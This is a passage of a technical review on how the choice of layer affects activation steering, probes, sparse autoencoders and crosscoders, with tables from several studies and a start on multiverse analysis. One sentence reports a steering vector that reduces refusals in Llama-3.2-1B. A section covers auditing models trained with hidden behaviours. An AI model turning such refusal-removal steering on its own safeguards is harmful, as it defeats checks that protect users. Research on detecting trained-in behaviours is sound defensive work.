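The study's main result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times stronger than steering at the layer where a probe reads emotion best. The figure comes from steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy on 30 prompts. The model has 28 layers, which the study numbers from 0 to 27.

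| Layers steered | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (best for the probe) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |

Steering at four layers has 26 times the effect of steering at layer 27 alone (0.549 versus 0.021). The two setups differ in the number of layers and the total amount of steering as well as in depth, because each of the four layers gets the full 12% push. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and going from layer 18 alone to all four layers multiplies it by another 3.6.

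The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is small. The effect at layer 27 could easily be zero, which would make the ratio undefined, or 0.10, which would make it about 5.

Wang and colleagues argue that depth matters more than the number of layers, citing the result at layer 18. However, the interval for layer 18 includes zero and overlaps considerably with the interval for layer 27. Steering four late layers together, with the same strength at each, would have been a fairer comparison with the four earlier ones.

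The study's full sweep is better evidence. Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers separately, for three emotions at two strengths, generating 16,800 texts. The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. At the higher strength, it peaked at +0.194 for joy (layer 18), +0.079 for anger (layer 17) and +0.040 for sadness (layer 20). Each peak is the highest of 28 noisy results, so all three are probably a little too high. Sadness also had a second peak at layer 5 when the steering was weaker. Still, steering worked best in the same part of the network for all three emotions and had little effect in the last three layers, which supports the main claim for this model without the factor of 26.

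### How far apart the peaks are

Before extending the study to the other two models, Wang and colleagues decided that either of two results would be enough to show that probe accuracy and steering effect vary differently across layers. The first was a correlation below 0.30 between the two measures across layers. The second was a gap of at least five layers between their peaks.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
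|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

All three models met the distance criterion, but none met the correlation criterion. The correlations were positive, so layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering too.

A gap of five layers can also easily arise by chance, since two layers drawn at random from 28 are at least five apart about 70% of the time. The gap is convincing only if both peaks would stay at the same layers with new data, and the evaluation-awareness probes in the previous section showed how far a peak can move when the curve is flat at the top.

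Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni is fairly flat near its peak. The layer with the highest accuracy was a bad place to steer, but the probe had already reached 95% of that accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for steering. A researcher who chose the earliest layer within 5% of the maximum would have picked layer 20 for both purposes. However, Wang and colleagues trained the probe on audio or images and tested it on text, and a probe trained directly on text might have peaked at a different layer.

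In MiniCPM the order is reversed, with the probe peaking nine layers before steering does, so advice to steer a little earlier than the best probe layer would have been wrong for it. Wang and colleagues instead recommend steering at a relative depth (layer number divided by the number of the last layer) of about 0.5 to 0.75, because the steering peaks fell between 0.48 and 0.74 while the probe peaks ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. They call this band an "architectural invariant", but three models are too few to support that description, since three random positions would be as close together as the steering peaks about one time in six.

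MiniCPM's steering peak at layer 19 is particularly doubtful, and may just be the highest point on a nearly flat curve. When Wang and colleagues steered the model towards joy at four layers together, the score rose by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122. The same procedure raised Phi-4's score by 0.415.

The explanation they suggest is that steering works best after the model has formed a concept but before it has settled on a word. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the logit lens typically ranked the word for the emotion around ten-thousandth until layer 22, and in the top two from layer 23. They expressed the idea as a formula:

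steer(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L_max − l − τ)

Here probe(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, and L_max is the last layer. The first factor is positive only if the concept is readable enough, and the second shrinks as fewer layers remain to act on the change. Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The formula then predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. The first two results are weak support for the formula, because it had two adjustable parameters and only one peak to match in each model.

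### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

Billa looked for a measurement that would show where to steer before anyone tried it. The result is the *Linear Accessibility Profile*, which consists of three measurements at each layer:

- the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right next token
- the extra accuracy that a nonlinear probe can reach
- the sensitivity of the output to a small random change at that layer

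Lens accuracy is the main predictor of how well steering works at a layer. To test it on Gemma-2-2B, Billa chose a target answer for each of five families of prompts. The steering vector was the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on the others. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across the 26 layers, the correlations between lens accuracy and steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, partly because both tend to rise with depth. With depth held constant, the correlation over all five families was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant.

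The table shows how much the target's probability rises at the layer each selection rule would choose. Billa didn't test the trained probe on two of the families because they had too few target prompts.

| Prompt family | Best of all 26 layers | Best lens accuracy, final layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
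| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The trained probe did badly on sequences because its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, which barely distinguished good layers from bad ones. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which one set of personality probes was perfect at every layer of 14 models. In the prompts behind those probes, the model had already answered "Yes" or "No" to a statement about itself, and Blas and colleagues think the probes were detecting those two words.

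Choosing layers with the lens worked well, but so did the much simpler rule of always steering at layer 24, the second to last. For this model, most of the benefit came from steering late. The lens result also depends on excluding the final layer, layer 25. If that layer is included, the lens method selects it for geography, where steering at layer 25 has 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer. Billa had a technical reason for the exclusion, since the lens's accuracy often drops abruptly at the last layer. The exclusion is still part of the selection rule, and without it geography would have been the one clear failure.

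The lens was more useful for predicting which concepts would respond to steering at all. For 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.84 in the other three models. Odd and even numbers were a clear exception in Gemma, with a peak lens accuracy of 27% but hardly any response to steering. When Billa applied the output head to that steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above the target.

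Steering at middle layers worked very poorly on these factual prompts. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the layers where the lens gives no right answers, steering never changed the target's probability by more than 0.006. Billa then tried to make models answer "Paris" to questions about London. Steering at layer 13 didn't change Gemma's completion of "Big Ben is located in", but steering at layer 22 made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13.

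But steering in the middle of a network can work. In Llama-3.2-1B, also with 16 layers, Billa's vector for reducing refusals had a strong effect from layer 8 onwards.

### Why the two studies disagree

On these factual prompts, Billa's rule selects the last quarter of the network, while Wang and colleagues recommend the quarter before it and found that the last few layers hardly responded. The two rules would probably select different layers even in the same model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the logit lens doesn't favour the emotion word until layer 23, so Billa's rule would select layer 23 or later, whereas the best single layers in the sweep by Wang and colleagues were 17 to 20.

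The most likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Billa measured the probability of a particular next token. A vector added near the end of the network can raise that probability almost directly if the output head turns it into the target token, such as "Paris". Wang and colleagues scored the tone of passages of up to 80 tokens. Making the word "joy" more likely doesn't make a passage joyful, and the model may need several more layers to turn the vector into suitable words at each position. Billa recognises this limit and suggests replacing top-token accuracy with another measure for properties such as sentiment.

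Steering strength also differed. Billa kept each vector's natural length, which can vary from layer to layer, whereas Wang and colleagues set the length to a fixed share of the activation's length, so the two sweeps compared layers on different scales. A direct test would steer one model with one set of vectors and score both the next token and the whole passage.

### Layer and strength together

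Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, show how much the comparison between layers can depend on steering strength. Developers use models that simulate human users to test AI assistants cheaply, but these simulated users tend to be too polite and cooperative. To make them more realistic, the researchers had a model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's side, then took the difference between the average activations as a "user role" vector.

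They added the vector to Qwen 3.5 9B while the model wrote requests to an assistant. Another model rated each request from 1 to 5 for how much it looked like a real user's. Unsteered requests averaged about 1.5. The columns below give the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length.

| Layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 2.22 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| 11 | 1.92 | 2.80 | 3.39 | 3.65 |
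| 12 | 1.95 | 3.13 | 3.56 | 3.88 |
| 13 | 1.96 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 3.83 |
| 14 | 1.68 | 2.10 | 2.70 | 3.42 |

The difference between layers 10 and 12 depends on steering strength. It is 0.17 points at a strength of 0.1, 0.90 at 0.2 and 0.33 at 0.4, so a researcher who tested only 0.1 might conclude that the choice of layer hardly matters. In a wider sweep of layers 1 to 31, increasing the strength helped reliably only around layers 11 to 13. From layer 16 onwards, a strength of 0.3 was often no better than 0.1, and from layer 19 it was sometimes worse. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat layer and strength as "a coupled choice".

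The highest-scoring setting isn't necessarily the best. At layer 11, going from 0.1 to 0.4 nearly doubled the rating, but the requests also became very short and mostly repeated the task description, with measured overlap rising from 0.30 to 0.71. Jeong and colleagues set an upper limit of 0.3 for this reason.

The useful layers and strengths also differed between models. Steering worked best near layer 12 and in layers 19 to 23 of Granite 3.3 8B, but mostly in layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 11 of Granite, none of the outputs had repeated-word errors at strengths up to 0.2, but 13% did at 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. The emotion study's band of 0.5 to 0.75 of model depth would have excluded the best layers in both Qwen 3.5 and Llama.

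After this sweep, the researchers used layer 11 of Qwen for their other experiments, including one on predicting when a user would give up on a conversation. Because they chose the layer on a different task, selection inflation isn't a concern in those experiments, but another layer might have worked better. The best steering strength depended on the measure. At a strength of 0.3, the simulated user gave up in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. The share in which it gave up at the right moment rose from 4.4% to 5.9% at a strength of 0.2, then fell back to 4.4% at 0.3.

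Steering strength is hard to compare across layers unless it has a meaningful unit. For a trait such as agreeableness, Blas and colleagues average the activations for statements that express the trait and, separately, for statements that express its opposite. Their unit is half the distance between the two averages, so a strength of 1 moves an activation from the midpoint to the trait's average. They then increase the strength at each layer until the text stops being fluent, because a fixed upper limit would suit some layers and not others.

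### Different inputs, different layers

A layer that works best on average may not be the best one for a particular prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured this on 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour. For each question they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

log p(answer showing the behaviour) − log p(other answer)

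They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the *steerability*. A slope of 1.2 means each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A negative slope means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

For each behaviour, Gadgil and colleagues first steered the models at one fixed layer for every question, the layer with the highest average steerability. They then found the best layer for each question. Average steerability was 55% higher with these individual layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% higher in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The individual layers were on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen.

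Those gains are an upper limit, because nobody can look up the best layer for a new question without first trying them all. The best of 32 layers also can't do worse than the fixed one, so some improvement was guaranteed. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the text of the question, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen:

| Model | One fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain | Gain with the best layer looked up |
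|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The share of questions with a positive slope rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The average gains persisted when the researchers changed the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and in nearly all tests with free-form answers.

Hase and colleagues also looked at individual inputs, but found that choosing a layer separately for each fact did not help. The results may differ because Hase and colleagues based the choice on tracing, which measures where information is, while Gadgil and colleagues trained a network on examples of which layer had worked best for steering. Researchers should probably use steering results to choose a steering layer, then check the choice on new prompts.

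### What a failed attempt shows

If a steering vector has no effect at one layer, this shows only that this vector, at this site and strength, didn't change this measure. The model may still represent and use the concept. In Billa's experiments, the same procedure that had no effect at layer 13 redirected answers at layer 22. The two results together are much more informative than the failure alone, because the success shows that the prompts, the method for building the vector and the measure can all work.

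Steering can change many answers even when its average effect is zero. Gadgil and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat's free-form answers safer by steering at one fixed layer. Average steerability was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. But 48% of the examples had a positive slope, so steering moved many answers in each direction and the effects cancelled out. When they instead steered at a layer predicted for each input, average steerability was 0.857.

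Testing too narrow a range of strengths can also make a steering method look worse than it is. Blas and colleagues largely followed the steering method of an earlier study, which had found that prompting was better than steering at giving models a personality. They searched a wider range of strengths, and steering beat the same prompting method on open-ended questions in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. They also changed other details, such as which tokens they steered, so the wider search may not explain all of the improvement. Trying many strengths also gives steering more chances to score well by luck, which makes the smallest gains less certain.

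In the Norwegian questionnaire study described earlier, steering at layer 15 mostly failed. Testing other layers at the same strength would only partly have explained why, because steering strength also matters.

Steering can fail even when every layer is tried. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with two methods that compress worked examples of a task, such as translating words into French, into a single vector. They tried the vectors at every layer, and for one of the methods they also varied the strength and the number of attention heads used to build the vector. Many models showed no improvement. A bad choice of layer can't explain these failures, so they are evidence against the two methods in those models, though they don't rule out that a different vector would work.

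A third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final prediction with its prediction at an earlier layer and favouring tokens whose probability has risen. It gave clear gains on a truthfulness test in only two of ten models, even after a search over ranges of earlier layers. Da Silva and colleagues followed the answers through the network and found a likely reason. The probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with any layer before the jump does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

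## Sparse autoencoders and other readouts across layers

A probe or steering vector is easy to compute at any layer, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may need a billion tokens of activations to train. Most researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained, so they tend to study the layers that have one.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that an SAE's features can't show which concepts two layers share, because each SAE describes only one site. A feature at layer 10 may have a close counterpart at layer 11, several partial ones or none, and researchers have to look for any matches after training.

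### Which layers have dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models. It offers a wider range of dictionary sizes at only four depths, which the model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists as 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%. A researcher who wants to compare dictionary sizes will probably use one of those four depths.

*The Model Organism Lottery*, the study of models with deliberately trained behaviours, tried SAEs only on its Gemma models, because few other models have them, and only at layer 22 of 26 (a relative depth of 0.85). On prompts unrelated to the trained behaviour, the SAE beat the noise floor in one of twelve models. The noise floor estimates how well a tool would score by chance, and is measured by looking for one behaviour in models trained to have another. The paper limits this finding to the one SAE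 it used, and one of the other 25 layers might work better.

### Counting features at one layer

Even when every layer has a dictionary, results from one layer may not hold for the others. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million features from six models and three SAE families (sets of SAEs trained with different recipes). They looked for *single-token features*, which respond to one word and its variants. For example, one feature in GPT-2 Small responds to "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following".

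They chose these features because anyone can check what they represent. For GPT-2 Small, they took the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and applied three tests:

- The strongest activation had to exceed the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens had to be forms of the same word.
- The top token had to be a complete word.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 24,576 features each. Of the 364 features that passed, 331 (91%) were in layer 0, 17 were in layer 1, and 16 were in the other ten layers combined. A researcher with only the layer 6 dictionary would have found two of these features and might have concluded that GPT-2 hardly uses them.

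In Gemma-2-2B, the features were spread much more evenly, with 3% in layer 0 and no more than 6% in any layer. Cho and colleagues conclude that the concentration in layer 0 is specific to GPT-2, but they counted features differently in the two models. For Gemma, they compared each feature's direction with the model's input vectors for tokens and kept only features in the top 1% of their layer on one measure. This limited each layer to about 164 of its 16,384 features, which would reduce any concentration in a single layer. GPT-2's layer 0 would have exceeded that 1% limit, since 1.35% of its features passed the original tests.

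Some kinds of features are concentrated in particular layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 features specific to particular languages in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Counting features at an early layer would therefore make the model look more multilingual than counting them at a late layer.

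### How similar neighbouring dictionaries are

Cho and colleagues also compared the dictionaries of neighbouring layers. For each dictionary, they found the 50 directions that account for most of the variation among its features, and measured the angles θ_i between the two 50-dimensional subspaces. The alignment is

(1/50) Σ cos θ_i

It equals 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random subspaces score about 0.85 × √(50/d), where d is the length of the model's activation vector. The last column below lists this score.

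| Model | Layers 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Average of later pairs | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

In GPT-2, the main directions at layers 0 and 1 are barely more similar than chance, while those of later neighbouring layers are nearly the same. Individual features also change sharply between layers 0 and 1, with 87% of layer 0 features having no close match at layer 1. So a result from layer 5 might well hold at layer 6, but a result from layer 0 may not hold at layer 1. In Gemma, alignment between neighbouring layers never gets close to 0.9, so the assumption that they have similar dictionaries is weaker throughout.

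### Removing a feature at different depths

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by deleting them one at a time. For a feature with direction w and activation f, they replaced the residual stream vector a with a − f·w and measured the change in the model's score, or logit, for the feature's token. In 178 of 208 layer conditions, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength, after correction for the number of tests.

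| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 |

Significant effects can still be very small. With everything else fixed, the median change of −0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope would lower the odds of the token by about 0.2%, and the median change of −0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B would lower them by about 31%.

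Deleting a GemmaScope feature in Gemma-2-2B lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But early deletions disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as late ones did. A researcher who measured only the output would therefore underestimate the effects of early features.

Some of that sevenfold difference may arise because the disruption score appears to be a total over all later layers. A layer in the first quarter of this model has roughly seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. The effect on the output also doesn't grow with depth in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average damage was largest at layer 1 (−1.83) and had shrunk to −0.11 by layer 30.

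### SAE family and layer together

The choice of SAE family can change the result at a given layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B, deleting single-token features had a significant effect with the BatchTopK SAE (p < 10⁻²⁸) but not with the GemmaScope SAE (p = 0.32). At layer 5, the effect was significant with both. Two teams using different SAEs could therefore disagree about whether these features matter if they studied layer 20, but agree if they studied layer 5.

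The two dictionaries may also contain features for different tokens, so Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of features for the same token in the same layer. On average, deleting the BatchTopK feature moved the token 278 places in the model's ranking, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. The gap was much wider in layers 0 to 18, where the averages were 324 for BatchTopK and 112 for GemmaScope, and the two dictionaries gave similar results in later layers. Deleting the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 lowered the token's logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK and 0.38 with GemmaScope.

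The cause isn't clear. The families differ in activation function, the rule that determines which features are active, but when the researchers compared two activation functions in otherwise similar dictionaries at layer 1, the difference was reversed. The remaining candidates are the training data, dictionary size and other parts of the training setup.

Comparisons with LlamaScope are harder to interpret because Cho and colleagues used it only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and used the other families only on GPT-2 and Gemma. When they deleted a LlamaScope feature, its token nearly always stayed close to its previous rank, which suggests that other features carried the same information. But this difference from the other families could come from the models, so the study relies on comparisons within the same model.

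### Different seeds at the same layer

SAE features can vary even when the model, layer and SAE family are fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features in a dictionary of 131,000 for one MLP of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 32,000 for Pythia-160M. Across nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE.

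SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds can learn different features, which complicates comparisons between layers. Suppose a feature for legal citations appears at layer 10 but not at layer 11. The model may have stopped representing legal citations that way, or the layer 11 SAE may have missed a feature that another seed would have found. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know what fraction of features two seeds share at the same layer. If it is 42%, then matching only 42% of features between layers 10 and 11 is no evidence that the layers differ.

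A shared seed can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suggest that an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring Gemma layers probably depended on the shared seed.

Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across seeds fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% in one of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of 15 features at one layer, and 93.3% of them matched across five seeds. A dictionary that small can sort reasoning into broad categories but can't represent the many specific concepts that researchers often want from an SAE.

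Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as

p_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

A feature counted as stable if p_i was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tor", and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable features were hard to reproduce individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A feature may therefore be missing only because the SAE divided that region differently.

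Stability also depends on the layer. The table gives the percentage of unstable features at two dictionary sizes.

| Model | Layer | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
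| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In Pythia, the larger dictionary has fewer unstable features than the smaller one at layer 4 but far more at layer 7. A researcher who checked only one of these layers would draw the wrong conclusion about the other, so a seed check has to cover every layer the study compares.

Training for longer reduces the share of unstable features, but in GPT-2 that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they collected features from several runs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones. The new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method reduces the dependence on one seed, but it requires several SAEs per layer and doesn't connect one layer's features to the next layer's.

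### Dictionaries that span several layers

A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on several layers at once. It combines their activations into one set of features, then uses those features to reconstruct each layer:

z = S(ReLU(Σ E_l x_l + b))

x̂_l = D_l z + b_l

Here x_l is the activation at layer l, z is the list of feature activations, and x̂_l is the reconstruction. E_l and D_l are learned matrices for each layer, b and b_l are learned constants, ReLU sets negative values to 0, and S keeps only the strongest features. Barez and colleagues distinguish causal crosscoders, which can't use later layers to explain earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which can.

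The same feature now has a direction at every layer, so researchers no longer have to match separate dictionaries. But a feature that is available at every layer doesn't necessarily depend on them all. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers in each of four models. To test a feature, they set one layer's input to zero and measured the relative change in the feature's activation, S_l. Its *functional coherence* is

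Σ S_l / max S_l

Suppose removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing each of four others changes it by 20%, and removing the remaining three changes nothing. The coherence is 1.6/0.8, or 2. Coherence ranges from 1, where the feature depends on one layer, to 8, where it depends equally on all of them.

Standard crosscoders averaged about 2 on the new measure. They had averaged more than 7 on an older measure, based on the size of the learned weights at each layer, which made their features look spread across the whole range of layers. One feature that simply detected digits scored 5.8 on the old measure and 1.0 on the new one.

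Demou and colleagues linked the weights of different layers. They also randomly hid some layers during training so that features couldn't rely on just one. In Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, while linking the weights alone left it at about 2.

The new crosscoders also classified text better, but this doesn't show that spanning more layers made their features more useful. In three of the four models, standard crosscoders scored between 47 and 51 out of 100, compared with about 65 for single-layer SAEs. With linked weights alone, scores were between 74 and 82 in all four models. Hiding layers, the step that increased coherence, lowered them to between 68 and 74.

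Researchers still have to choose which layers to include and how often to hide a layer during training. Demou and colleagues used eight layers from the middle of each network. How often a layer is hidden affects how many layers a feature appears to span. The main results come from one training run per version, so they don't show whether another seed would find the same features.

Another approach keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains each one to predict the next. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) found that this produced closer matches between neighbouring layers than comparable methods did across eight language models. Because the training rewards such matches, they are weak evidence that the model itself carries the same concept from layer to layer. Kaneko and colleagues therefore also tested the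 effects of removing features.

### When a tool works at one layer and fails at another

Other readouts can also give opposite results at different layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models finetuned on a narrow topic. It subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and looked for traces of the topic in the difference. It focused on the middle layer, where representations were expected to be richest, and found clear traces.

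*The Model Organism Lottery* used a similar method on models with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. It trained three behaviours into them: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. It then applied the logit lens to the activation differences at layers 7, 14 and 15 and added up the probabilities of related words among the top 100 tokens.

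At layer 7, the middle layer, the logit lens produced a signal above the noise only for the submarine behaviour. The table gives the average probability of submarine-related words for five ways of training this behaviour. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers, and transcript training uses example conversations. "Integrated" means the examples were part of the model's normal training, and "mixed" means unrelated data was added.

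| Training method | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, integrated | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference, mixed | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference, unmixed | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The last row has the weakest reading of the five at layer 14 and by far the strongest at layer 15. The paper's main question is which training methods make a behaviour harder to detect, and with this tool the answer depends on which of these two neighbouring layers is read. Layer 15 is the last layer, so a reading there is close to comparing the two models' outputs and may reveal little about earlier processing.

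Later layers weren't better for every behaviour. In six of the seven Italian food models, the raw reading was highest at layer 7, although none of those readings counted as above noise in the paper.

With steering, the ranking of layers reversed more clearly between behaviours. The researchers added the activation difference to the model while it answered unrelated prompts, and a second model tried to guess the trained behaviour from the text. Steering worked considerably better at layer 7 than at the later layers for Italian food, but the later layers were better for submarines. A layer chosen on held-out prompts for one behaviour would therefore have been a poor choice for the other. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, worked at both layers tested (7 and 14). They often worked much better at one of the two, but which one was better followed no consistent pattern.

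Researchers who tested only layer 7 could have reported that the logit lens fails on these models and that steering works for Italian food but less well for submarines. If they had tested only the last two layers, they would have reached nearly the opposite conclusions. Researchers who say a tool works or fails should therefore name the layers they tested.

The paper's main charts give each model's score at its best layer, out of two for activation oracles and three for the other tools. Choosing the best layer inflates these scores somewhat, and the researchers note that their intervals for activation oracles don't account for this choice. The scores also overstate what an auditor could achieve with an unfamiliar model. The researchers knew the behaviour, so they could tell which layer had produced the best guess. An auditor who steered at all three layers would have three sets of guesses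 and no known behaviour to check them against.

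## Multiverse analysis: reporting every defensible choice

A *multiverse analysis* runs the same analysis with every defensible combination of choices and reports every result with the choices that produced it. It suits cases like those in the previous section, where a tool worked at one layer and failed at another.

### The original multiverse

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed two psychology studies that had reported that women's religious and political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. When turning the raw answers into a dataset, the original researchers had made five decisions that they could reasonably have made differently. Where possible, Steegen et al. took alternatives to these decisions from the same researchers'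 other papers.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 3 (2 in the first study) |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

These options gave 180 combinations for the first study and 270 for the second. Some were inconsistent, such as excluding women based on their reported cycle length but estimating their next period from a computed one. Removing these left 120 combinations for the first study and 210 for the second.

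The first study had reported a significant effect on religiosity (p = .012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below .05. In the second study, 88 of the 210 did. Steegen et al. printed the p-values in a grid arranged by choice, which showed which choices changed the results. One answer to the relationship question, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The effect on social attitudes was almost always significant when these women were counted as single, and never when they were counted as being in a relationship.

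Steegen et al. recommend using such a grid to "deflate" the multiverse by improving theory or measurement until fewer options are defensible. A clearer relationship question alone would have reduced the 120 and 210 combinations to 40 and 70. For layers, the equivalent would be finding out why a result changes with depth.

### The specification curve

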